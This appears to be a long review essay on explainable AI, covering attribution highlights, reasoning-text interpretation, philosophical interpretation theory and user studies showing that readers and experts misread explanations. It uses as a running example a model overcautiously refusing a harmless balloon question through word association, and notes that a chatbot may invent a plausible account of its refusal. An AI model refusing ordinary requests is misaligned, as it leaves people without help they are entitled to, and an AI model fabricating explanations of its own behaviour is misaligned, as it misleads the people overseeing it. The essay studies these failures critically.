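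Their example for feature attribution is a model that classes the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, with "Mexican" highlighted. One reader may think the country mattered, and that "Indian" would have changed the classification. Another may think the kind of food mattered, and that "fish" would have changed it. These readers will expect different things from the next review, even though they saw the same highlight. The shaded words in the balloon request can also be read in two ways. Someone who thinks the model took "blow up" to mean an explosion will expect it to answer once the user mentions a birthday party. Someone who thinks the words trigger an apology whatever they mean will expect another refusal.

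Concept detection leaves the opposite gap, because it names a concept without showing what in the image triggered it. Suppose a model classes a cat as a carnivore, and a tool reports that the model represented the concept "whiskers". Readers will assume the cat's whiskers triggered it, but the model may have mistaken long blades of grass in the background for whiskers. If so, it will treat other animals photographed in long grass the same way, whether or not they have whiskers. A rationale such as "because it has whiskers" has the same weakness, and Jacovi and colleagues add that natural language may strengthen the impression of a human mind behind it. Newer models produce longer reasoning text, but readers still have to guess which steps mattered, and experiments have measured how often they guess wrong.

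The methods all explain the model in isolation, so none of them covers external causes. This omission matters more when the model is part of a product. For example, if a separate filter had blocked an answer about balloons, examining the model's representations would not explain the refusal.

The checklist can show which parts of an explanation are missing, but not whether the parts provided are true. The rationales that the framework covers were short, whereas a current chatbot can supply every part on request. It can explain a refusal by writing that the words "blow up" made it think of explosives, and that it would have answered if the user had written "inflate". This explanation is complete by the framework's standard, though the chatbot may have made it up. Completeness still helps, because someone can check each claim. Here the user can resend the request with "inflate" instead.

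### Can a false story pass?

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives the reader a coherent mental model, meaning one that further observations of the AI's behaviour don't contradict. In their analogy, a person who believes that a ball under a cup still exists will find it there when she lifts the cup. A reader who meets a contradiction can revise her idea of the system and test it again, so they don't count a contradiction as failure, and they want explanations to be interactive. The process ends when a sufficient search turns up no more contradictions. They leave it to society and regulators to decide how much searching is sufficient.

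By this definition, a story can misdescribe the process and still succeed. Jacovi and colleagues call faithfulness a useful but not a necessary condition, because a faithful explanation is more likely to stay free of contradictions, but an unfaithful one may do so too. They argue that people accept each other's explanations without a guarantee that they are correct. They also point out that the usual measures of faithfulness are tests for contradictions. For example, one checks whether similar inputs receive similar explanations, and another checks whether a simple stand-in model reproduces the large model's outputs.

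This standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict a system, provided that the search is thorough. In Kim and Kim's experiment, the version of the model that had learned to associate "shoot" with refusals still answered 72 percent of harmless requests about shooting. A user who believes that it refuses only when there is a real danger, and who tries three such requests, has a 37 percent chance (0.72³) of getting three answers and seeing nothing wrong. With ten requests, the chance falls to about 4 percent. Even if the model refuses one, she can keep her theory by deciding that the model is merely overcautious. The definition doesn't limit such amendments, so a theory can meet it without passing much of a test.

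The standard is less suitable for someone who wants to change the system. Two accounts can fit every observed output but imply retraining different things. Jacovi and colleagues define coherence in terms of further behaviour, but a researcher can also alter the model's internal state and check whether the account still holds. Counting these results as observations too gives researchers more chances to detect a false account.

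### Interpreting a stranger

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which the system is a person. In the 1970s Donald Davidson asked how someone with no prior knowledge of a stranger could work out what the stranger believes and means. Davidson called this radical interpretation. It is difficult because working out what the stranger means requires knowing what he believes, and vice versa. If he says "gavagoo" whenever it rains, the word may mean rain, but only if he believes that it is raining. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked more broadly what determines the beliefs, desires and meanings of a man called Karl, given all the physical facts about him, including his history and everything happening inside him.

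Davidson and Lewis both relied on a principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter looks for a theory that finds the stranger "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, or how the stranger's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, or how they fit the world. Lewis thought that a crude version would credit the stranger with knowledge he had no chance to acquire. In Lewis's version, the interpreter should attribute to the stranger the mistakes she would have made with his evidence and training. She should interpret him as learning from evidence the same way she does, so that their different experiences lead to their different beliefs, and as having the same basic values behind his different desires.

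The car with the dirty camera is easy to interpret charitably, because anyone who saw a 5 where the sign had a 2 would have driven at 50. The balloon model is harder, because no ordinary speaker of English hears a threat in "How do I blow up a balloon?" A charitable reader therefore looks for a sensible worry and finds the one in the model's reply, that balloons can hurt people. Reading charitably thus leads her to favour the plausible explanation, even though one based on word association fits the experiments better.

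Lewis added a principle of rationalisation: the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl should make his behaviour reasonable, ideally by giving what he does the highest expected utility. This leaves some freedom, because a belief and a desire can trade off against each other. Let p be the probability that the balloon model assigns to the request being about explosives, H the harm it sees in helping with explosives, and B the benefit it sees in answering an innocent question. If refusing is worth nothing either way, refusing is the better choice when

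pH > (1 − p)B.

The refusal makes sense if the model thinks explosives are likely (p = 0.6) and gives harm and benefit equal weight (H = B). It also makes sense if the model thinks explosives are very unlikely (p = 0.01) but gives harm 10,000 times the weight of benefit (H = 10,000B). Suppose the user now mentions a child's party, and p falls to a tenth of its value. The first model will answer and the second will still refuse, so in this case observing more behaviour can distinguish the two interpretations. Quine and Davidson doubted that there is always a single correct interpretation. Lewis replied that if two different interpretations ever fitted all the constraints perfectly, that would prove only that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints.

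Interpreting a speaker charitably means assuming that he learns from evidence roughly as we do, shares our basic values, acts on his beliefs and usually says what he believes. These assumptions are fair among humans, who have similar brains and upbringings. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had posed the problem too individualistically, as though Karl, the person being interpreted, had no others of his kind. A language model's kind is other language models, and most readers know little about them. Because the model learned to write like people, it seems more like them than the rest of its history warrants.

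### What could replace charity

Lewis said that his problem was not a real-life task, and with humans it can't be, because nobody has anything like the full physical facts about Karl. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that we come much closer with AI systems. Researchers with access to a network can record its numerical settings, activity, inputs and outputs, and can find out what it would do under other conditions. Davidson's interpreter, as Chalmers reads Davidson, had only behaviour to go on. Chalmers proposes to work from the computational facts about a system, and relevant facts about its environment, to its propositional attitudes. These are stances towards a claim, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be.

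Chalmers argues that we need to know more than which concepts are active in a network. A network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent that people should be killed, or that they should not. Even when we know the whole claim, it matters greatly whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move would win (with 80 percent confidence) and the resulting goal of making that move.

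One objection is that AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs. Chalmers avoids it by widening the notion to "generalized propositional attitudes", which even a thermostat can have, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. In later work, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes chatbots as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers is stipulating how to use these words, not offering a theory of belief. The stipulation lets people discuss what a model treats as true without settling whether it has a mind. Lay readers who hear that a model "believes" something are unlikely to notice that the word is being used in this stipulated sense.

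Access to the network lets researchers test what its internal states represent in two ways, neither of which depends on the system resembling us. The first is to check whether a state carries information about something, as when a pattern of activity appears whenever there is a cat in the picture. The second is to check how the system uses the state. Chalmers describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues that applied both tests to a network trained to play the board game Othello. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the network's activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece. When they changed the activity from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece. To test the car this way, an engineer would look for a state that tracks which limit the software has read, then alter it and see whether the car changes speed.

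With these tests, an interpreter can rely less on charity. She no longer has to assume that the system represents the world as she does or that its account of itself is sincere. But she still has to find it roughly rational in how it uses its representations. To say that the Othello network made moves suited to a white piece, Li and colleagues had to assume that it was trying to play properly. Chalmers himself thinks that some link between wanting, believing and acting is part of what these words mean.

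The methods are also much better at finding something like beliefs than at finding goals. Training a probe requires examples in which the researcher already knows the truth, and it is easy to know where the pieces are on a board but hard to know what a system wants. The refusal direction in Joad and colleagues' models shows the difficulty. It does well on the test of use, because researchers can produce or suppress refusals with it, but it could be a judgement that the request is dangerous or something closer to an instruction to decline. Researchers could test this by removing the direction and asking the model only whether a request is dangerous. The direction would look more like a judgement if the model's verdicts changed along with its refusals, and more like an instruction if the model still called the request dangerous but no longer declined it.

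## What do readers take from an explanation that it does not say?

Most people who read an explanation can't test it by removing a direction from the network, so they fill its gaps with what they already believe and with cues from how it looks. Experimenters have measured some of what readers add. Word highlights are a good first example because a darker red simply means that the word mattered more, which should leave little room for error.

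### The same red on a longer word

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 people 150 short sentences from online reviews, with words shaded red. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to an AI that judged whether reviews were positive. The researchers had chosen the shades at random, so the shade was the only relevant information. Two words in the same shade should have received the same average rating, whatever the words were.

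Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other factors mattered too. Ratings rose with word length, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word gets a bigger red box. They were also higher in short sentences and rose gradually over the session. Emotionally charged words scored higher than neutral ones in the same shade, which suggests people were partly rating how much the word would have mattered to them. Some comments support this. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would be important and gave it a 3, "even though the AI coded it as red color". Another wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice" a faintly shaded surname.

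This habit defeats much of the purpose of highlights. In Kim and Kim's refusal experiments, the word scores often pointed to meaningless words. A reader who discounts such words because they look unimportant ignores evidence that the model relies on something odd.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and an AI that supposedly checked facts, and then with 60 English speakers and scores from a real attribution method. Word length distorted the ratings in all three experiments. Sentence length, position in the session and the rank of the word's shade within its sentence each distorted them in two. Emotional charge, capital letters, grammatical role, position in the sentence and how common the word is each had an effect in one. The effect of rank may not be a mistake, since it is sensible for readers who haven't seen the darkest red to judge a shade by comparing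 it with others in the sentence.

In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a follow-up with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. They again found effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and position in the session, but the effects of sentence length and rank did not reappear when the shades were random. They also tested whether the shade of one word changes how people read the next, for example whether a dark "New" makes "York" seem more important in "New York". With random shades, people's ratings of a word moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, and away from a neighbour's shade if they didn't. When the shades showed scores from a Shapley method, ratings within phrases moved towards the shade of the word on the right instead. So neighbouring words affect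 people's ratings, but nobody can yet predict in which direction. The balloon request has the same difficulty, because a tool scores "blow" and "up" separately while a reader sees one verb.

Some of these distortions are easy to fix. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar for each word, the effect of word length disappeared, since a long word's bar is no wider than a short word's. Most of the other distortions remained.

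### True explanations, false conclusions

Real highlights can also mislead because the method behind them is only approximate. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, ruled this out by using models simple enough to explain exactly. One was a decision tree and the other a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. Both predicted from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease. Two hundred people in the UK each saw four kinds of explanation, all of them accurate:

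- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the rest stay fixed.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence describing a small change that would have led to a different prediction, such as a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30.
- **Model description:** the tree itself, or the equation and its weights.

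For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could settle only one of them from the explanation. The bar chart, for instance, shows whether glucose is the most important measurement, but not whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of each measurement's effect.

| Explanation | Correct about what it contains | Correct that the rest can't be inferred |
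|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model description | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients that Xuan and colleagues report. Random guessing among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance with three of the four formats. "Cannot infer" was the correct answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Their average confidence was almost as high for the statements they couldn't settle (67 out of 100) as for those they could (72). With the bar chart and the model description, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who realised that they couldn't draw one.

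Participants rated the decision surface and the bar chart as the easiest to understand, but they also over-read these two the most. Xuan and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias leads people to assume that whatever an explanation displays must matter most. Grice's maxim of relevance would lead to the same assumption, since a person who mentioned only glucose and BMI would presumably think them the important ones. The assumption was false for the decision surface, because the researchers had picked its two measurements at random from those the model used. Only about a quarter of participants recognised that the decision surface did not show whether "BMI and Glucose are the MOST influential factors".

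In the study's cleanest comparison, participants judged the same statement after reading a counterfactual, and 39 percent recognised that they couldn't tell. Perhaps people don't notice when to stop inferring from a map that is easy to read, whereas working through an "if" sentence reminds them how little it covers. But confused people would also choose "cannot infer", and the scoring would count this as insight. The counterfactuals evidently confused many people, since barely half correctly judged what the sentence did contain. However, the least confident participants chose "cannot infer" hardly more often than average, which counts against this explanation.

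The evidence that easier explanations are generally more misleading is weaker than the paper's title suggests. People found the model description by far the hardest, rating it 2.3 points below the decision surface on a seven-point scale, yet they over-read it almost as much. The statements also differed between formats. Someone who agreed that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk may have been using what she knew about diabetes, without reading anything into the bar chart. The study does show that an explanation can be entirely faithful and still leave most readers with a belief it doesn't support.

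### How well people think they understand

People often overestimate how well they understand things, which makes it harder for readers to guard against reading too much into an explanation. In a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, participants rated how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, tried to explain them, and then lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It is stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a machine mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. Another is that people don't know quite what a complete explanation would contain, so they don't notice how much they are missing.

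A list of influential factors names the parts of a decision, so it might well produce this illusion. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked people to imagine that they were lending money through a website. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a default risk estimated by a random forest of 100 trees. Red and blue shading showed how far each fact about the borrower had moved the estimate up or down from the average, according to a Shapley method. One group of 107 worked alone online, and another of 40 worked with a moderator on a video call. Both groups rated their understanding at each stage from 1 to 7, where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the factors and 7 meant knowing their exact effects and how they interact.

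| When they rated their understanding | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | not measured |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After predicting the model's output in eight questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made people feel that they understood the model better. On eight questions, the online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. By the end, 72 percent of the online group and 63 percent of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The online group finished less confident than they were before seeing any explanations.

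People can be expected to lower their rating after a poor score, so the writing stage, which came before any feedback, is a better test of the illusion. After writing, 48 percent of the moderated group lowered their rating, compared with 25 percent of the online group, whose average fall was too small to rule out chance. The moderated group also spent longer writing, about 11 minutes against 7, so it may take some effort to discover that you can't explain something.

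The questions were fairly strict, since six of them asked people which of five ranges the model's estimate fell in, and the wrong answers were often close. Chromik and colleagues didn't test anyone before showing the explanations, so we can't tell from the scores whether the explanations helped. The scores do show that people who felt they understood the model could rarely predict it, which a survey that stopped after the second stage would have missed.

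Six participants thought aloud, and their remarks suggest that they went wrong by drawing general rules from single rows. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, overlooking other facts, such as gender, that had also affected the estimate. The shading showed how much a fact had counted for one borrower, but the same fact could count more or less for the next, because in a random forest its effect depends on everything else about the person. Users of the bar chart made the opposite mistake, inferring what would happen to one patient from the whole model.

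### Which sentence made the difference?

Readers tend to read more into reasoning text than into a chart, because the text reads like a train of thought in which each sentence leads to the next. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on.

They defined dependence by deletion. Let q be the question, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the sentences of the reasoning text, and let M(q, …) be the sentence the model writes next when given everything in the brackets. A target sentence sₜ depends on an earlier sentence s_c if

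M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c),

where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. There must be at least one sentence between s_c and the target. Otherwise the model would simply write the deleted sentence again. The models always chose the likeliest next word, so chance could not cause a difference, and a separate language model judged whether the meaning had changed.

One of the questions concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. How many metres does he run in total? The model begins its reasoning with some remarks, four of which the researchers marked as candidates:

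- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres.
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose the candidate whose removal would make the model write something else. As a hint, they also got the opening of the replacement sentence, "So first, maybe I should find". The correct answer is C, though B looks like the natural choice because it contains the fact that the target repeats.

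Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions about 30 reasoning texts, with bonuses for high scores. The texts came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving school maths problems. Participants got 29.0 percent right on average, against 25 percent for guessing. The best scored 48 percent, and neither a technical background nor extra time made a detectable difference. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek's texts but only 20.9 percent on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, so their expectations were leading them away from the right answer on those texts.

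Pooling participants' answers improved accuracy a little. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer to 25 of the 50 questions, and the results section reports that 40 percent of those majority answers were right. The abstract says 42 percent, which is impossible with 25 questions. The most popular answer was also right 40 percent of the time across all 50 questions. Levy and colleagues call the consensus "a shared illusion", but it was right more often than the average individual, so readers' common instincts are not worthless.

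### What deleting a sentence measures

The low score matters only to the extent that the test is relevant. Levy and colleagues measured what the model wrote immediately after a deletion. The judge compared meanings, so rewording alone doesn't count as a change, but a change of order does. When C is missing, the model doesn't state the length of a sprint next, but it could still do so one sentence later and arrive at 540 metres. Both models had solved every problem in the study, and Levy and colleagues did not check whether any deletion changed an answer.

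In another of their examples, the model is working out how long a download takes and writes, "First, let me break down the problem into parts." Without that sentence, the model later restores the missing step by writing, "Let me break it down step by step", where the target sentence had been. In a third example, the model has added up the price of some glasses and asks, "Wait, is that right?" According to the test, this question depends on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model goes straight to stating the total. Most participants chose a sentence that calculated the discount, and the total does depend on the discount.

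Deletion can also miss a real dependence. If someone deletes B, the model can still get the figure of 60 metres from the question. The target then appears not to depend on B, even if the model had been using B before the deletion. A reader who chose B because the target repeats its content may have been right about where the model got the number.

Other researchers have measured influence on the answer directly. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten maths problems that it solved only some of the time. For each sentence S in its reasoning, they had the model finish the solution 100 times with S in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set they used the solutions in which a sentence with a different meaning had taken the place of S. They then compared the final answers:

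importance(S) = D[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions move apart. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt had more influence than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. This gives some support to Levy and colleagues, since "let me break this down" is a kind of plan. But when Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model and made it answer at once, the calculations mattered most. Whether readers are right to pick out the calculations therefore depends on which of these two reasonable measures we use.

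Bogdan and colleagues also measured whether one sentence makes another more likely to appear anywhere later in the text, not just immediately after it. On that measure, C would probably have almost no effect on "Each sprint is 60 meters", because the model needs the figure at some point. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an idea after someone removes it, as happened in the download problem. It proposes measuring a sentence's importance by keeping its content out of the whole text.

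There seems to be no published replication of the reading test. The three researchers who ran it, with Shauli Ravfogel, have since proposed an account of reasoning text that would explain the result. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning text is working storage rather than a description of the work. They compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses her memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. She would write whatever helped her continue, leave out much of her thinking, and perhaps give words private meanings. They illustrate this with a program that correctly computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes each number with 10 added, so anyone reading its notes would misunderstand them.

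The comparison explains how reasoning text can improve an answer without describing how the model reached it. It doesn't show that the models in the reading test were using words in a private sense, and "Each sprint is 60 meters" gives no sign of it. The reading test also doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that models use language in a way foreign to people. That would require knowing how well readers do with a person's reasoning. If James's teacher solved the problem aloud, we don't know whether listeners could tell which of her remarks, if left out, would have changed her next one. Nobody can rerun her reasoning without a remark to check, so there is no human score to compare with the 29 percent.

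## Do experts read explanations more accurately than laypeople?

Experts read some explanations more accurately than laypeople do, but it depends on what they are experts in. They may know how AI systems work, the subject of the decision, or the method that produced the explanation. A radiologist who has never heard of Shapley values may see at once that a model has highlighted a harmless shadow. An engineer may build models for years without learning what the scores on an attribution chart mean.

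### Three robots with one program

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students taking an undergraduate AI course with 83 online workers who had no knowledge of programming or AI. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The same program controlled all three robots, so they took identical actions and differed only in the text that appeared as they moved. The first robot's text gave reasons in everyday language, the second's only stated its actions ("I will move right"), and the third's was a row of numbers without labels. The numbers were the program's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring, and the program always chose the action with the highest number.

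Participants ranked the robots on how intelligent, friendly and understandable they were, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance after failing. Across both groups, the robot that gave reasons ranked highest. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its actions, whose odds were 2.7 times those of the robot with the numbers. The groups differed over the other two robots. Compared with students, laypeople had about twice the odds of ranking the robot that announced its actions higher and about half the odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher.

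The students found the announcements easier to understand than the numbers, but they ranked the robot that showed numbers as more intelligent than the one that made announcements. Many took the numbers as a sign that the robot used an algorithm, and thought they could use them to debug it if it failed, even though they couldn't say what the numbers meant. A few worked out that the robot chose the highest number, and fewer still guessed that the numbers measured expected reward, although their course had already taught and tested them on this technique. Some laypeople were impressed by the numbers because they couldn't understand them. One wrote that, having failed to understand the robot's output, "I deemed it to be intelligent". Laypeople liked the announcements because they could check that the robot did what it said.

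Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted. The robots ran on the same program, so the numbers were no evidence that one was cleverer. The numbers also showed only which action the program rated highest, not how it arrived at the ratings, which limits their use for debugging. This is a fair criticism of anyone who trusted the numbers because they looked mathematical, but the students had some reason to value them, since no other display came from the decision itself. The reasons came from a separate translation model, which the researchers had built to produce what a person might have said in the robot's place. So both groups gave their highest rankings to an explanation designed to be plausible, though the students at least saw some value in the numbers, which were the most faithful explanation.

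The evidence that students were more easily impressed than laypeople is also mixed. Students ranked the robot with the numbers higher than laypeople did for confidence, understandability and deserving a second chance, but the difference in their intelligence rankings could have been random. Participants didn't have to predict a robot's next move, so the study shows which explanations they preferred, not how accurately they read them.

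### Charts that data scientists could not describe

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, also tested the accuracy of data scientists using standard tools. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about what goes wrong in their work. They built those problems into a model that predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 in 1994. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average, as someone might to fill in missing values. This made the model's predictions spike at 38.

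Eleven other data scientists at the company examined the model with one of two tools. One tool draws a separate curve for each input to a generalised additive model, which is simple enough that the curves together give the prediction. The other, the popular software package SHAP, calculates Shapley scores for a more complex model. Kaur and colleagues had planted four faults in the data and asked a question about each. Participants made only 11 of a possible 44 detections, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as one. One participant who saw the spike at 38 said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They did much better on a question about modelling in general, with ten of the 11 seeing a problem with still using a model trained on 1994 data.

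Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw the same kinds of charts and had a tutorial to consult. Each chart had an axis showing a score. For charts that explained a single prediction, 5.6 percent of participants described this axis accurately, and for the other charts 1.9 percent did. About half misunderstood it completely, often taking the score for the model's prediction. Yet two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not for real use, so at least 60 percent favoured deploying a model whose charts they could not accurately describe. Some of them were relying on the model's performance figures or on their own intuition, so the charts were not the only reason for these ratings.

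The researchers rearranged the labels for about half of the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did.

People who had used machine learning for longer were better at factual questions about the charts, such as which input ranked third, and gave lower deployment ratings. These links come from exploratory analyses, and the correlation between experience and doubts about the model was modest (0.27). But one participant with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the rearranged charts, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in age. Kaur and colleagues think the difference depended on whether people understood the tool. General experience with AI rarely taught people what the scores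 meant.

### Practitioners since then

The survey is six years old and covered only tables of data, not language models. A survey in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) suggests that practitioners still choose their tools casually. It questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and they could give several reasons for their choice. Of these, 18 had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because it was backed by rigorous research. Kaur's participants had reasoned similarly, and one said of SHAP that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

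Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not checked its faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, used by 15 people, was comparing the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Even so, 26 of the 34 found the methods at least moderately helpful, though people who liked them may have been more willing to respond.

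Studies of how people read claims about a network's internal workings are rarer and smaller. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, showed 18 computer science students attribution scores and circuit diagrams, along with explanations written by another AI model. They found no significant link between experience with language models and scores on a comprehension test, and concluded that the written explanations had helped to close the gap. But novices averaged 95 percent on the test, which left experienced students little room to do better. Nobody took the test without the written explanations, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped. Between 8 and 13 percent of the factual statements in the explanations of attribution scores also failed automatic checks.

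There is little direct evidence about expertise in the explanation method itself. In *XALIGN* (2026), a few people tried a tool that shows attribution scores next to rules extracted from a model. Those with a background in explanation methods found it easier to connect the scores to the rules than a specialist in meteorological data did, but everyone had trouble seeing why the model had made a particular prediction. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a review of the field, found that studies assessing transparency included almost no AI experts. It isn't clear what training would help people read reasoning text, since a technical background made no detectable difference in Levy and colleagues' reading test.

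### Knowing the subject

Expertise in the subject mostly helps people judge the answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports a similar pattern from experiments on skin disease by Xu and colleagues, in which the advice came with explanations. Laypeople showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

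Experts may resist bad advice without having read the explanation well. Earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts also tend to discount good advice, so some of their resistance may be a general reluctance to take advice. They may also not need the explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who already knew how to solve a problem judged a model's answer most accurately when they saw only the solution.

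It is unclear whether explanations help specialists less than other people. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), marking the relevant area on an X-ray improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors by 5.7 percent. Radiologists improved by 3.4 percent, which could have been chance, but the two gains are too close to show that the groups differ. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), dermatologists' average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 percent when explanations accompanied the AI's predictions, though 20 of the 76 got worse. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants differed in medical experience, but only five analysed whether the difference mattered.

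None of these medical studies asked doctors what had caused the model's output, and medical knowledge may not help them much in judging that. A radiologist who sees a highlighted tumour will probably think that the model used the right part of the image, because she would have looked there herself. But she can't infer that the tumour affected the model's output from knowing that it matters to the diagnosis.

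### The developer and the regulator

Two people can both understand a chart and still disagree about whether it explains anything. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026), a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, gives the hypothetical example of a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot carefully and disagree in this way. The usual standards for explanations, such as faithfulness and stability, mostly concern how an explanation relates to the model rather than to the reader's question.

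Suppose that a bank's model refuses a loan, and the plot gives the applicant's postcode the largest score. The developer wants to know which inputs pushed the application over the threshold, and the plot shows this. The regulator wants to know whether the bank would have lent to the applicant if she had belonged to a different ethnic group. He accepts that the postcode contributed most, but the plot doesn't show whether it was a proxy for ethnicity or for local house prices.

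Philosophers encountered this problem in the deductive-nomological account, which Carl Hempel developed in the mid-twentieth century and which holds that to explain something is to deduce it from general laws and particular facts. A sound deduction may not answer the question, however. We can deduce the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but this doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

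*Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (2026) sorts questions by subject. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the data, so nobody can answer it by studying the model alone. A question about how much weight an input has is about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about one decision. Each type of question requires a different causal analysis.

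One response is to tailor explanations to their readers. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) presents a system that turns the same attribution scores into different texts for clinicians, patients and data scientists, with "non-alarming" language for patients. This may make the scores easier to understand, but rewording them can't tell a patient whether treatment would lower her risk, which requires new evidence. *Explanation for Whom?* rejects separate explanations for separate audiences. It proposes a single record that gives each legitimate question its own labelled answer and leaves any conflict between the answers visible, a property it calls hospitality. In the loan case, the record might show that the postcode had the largest score and also that the model would have refused the applicant at any address because of her debts alone.

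People who consider explanations from a legal perspective also judge them by what people can do with them. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against the European Union's data protection law. Some found SHAP plots confusing, and two thought the plots could mislead. But one participant thought customers could use them to contest a decision "even if they do not understand the explanation", because the plots show where to inquire further.

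Credibility is by definition relative to the audience, but whether an explanation deserves it depends on the question, and the same question requires the same evidence for any audience. If the bank later faces a discrimination complaint and the developer has to answer it, the plot will be as inadequate for her as it was for the regulator. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the related point that when language models explain people's choices, a claim about what someone paid attention to requires evidence such as eye movements, while a claim about fear of losses requires a test that changes what counts as a loss.

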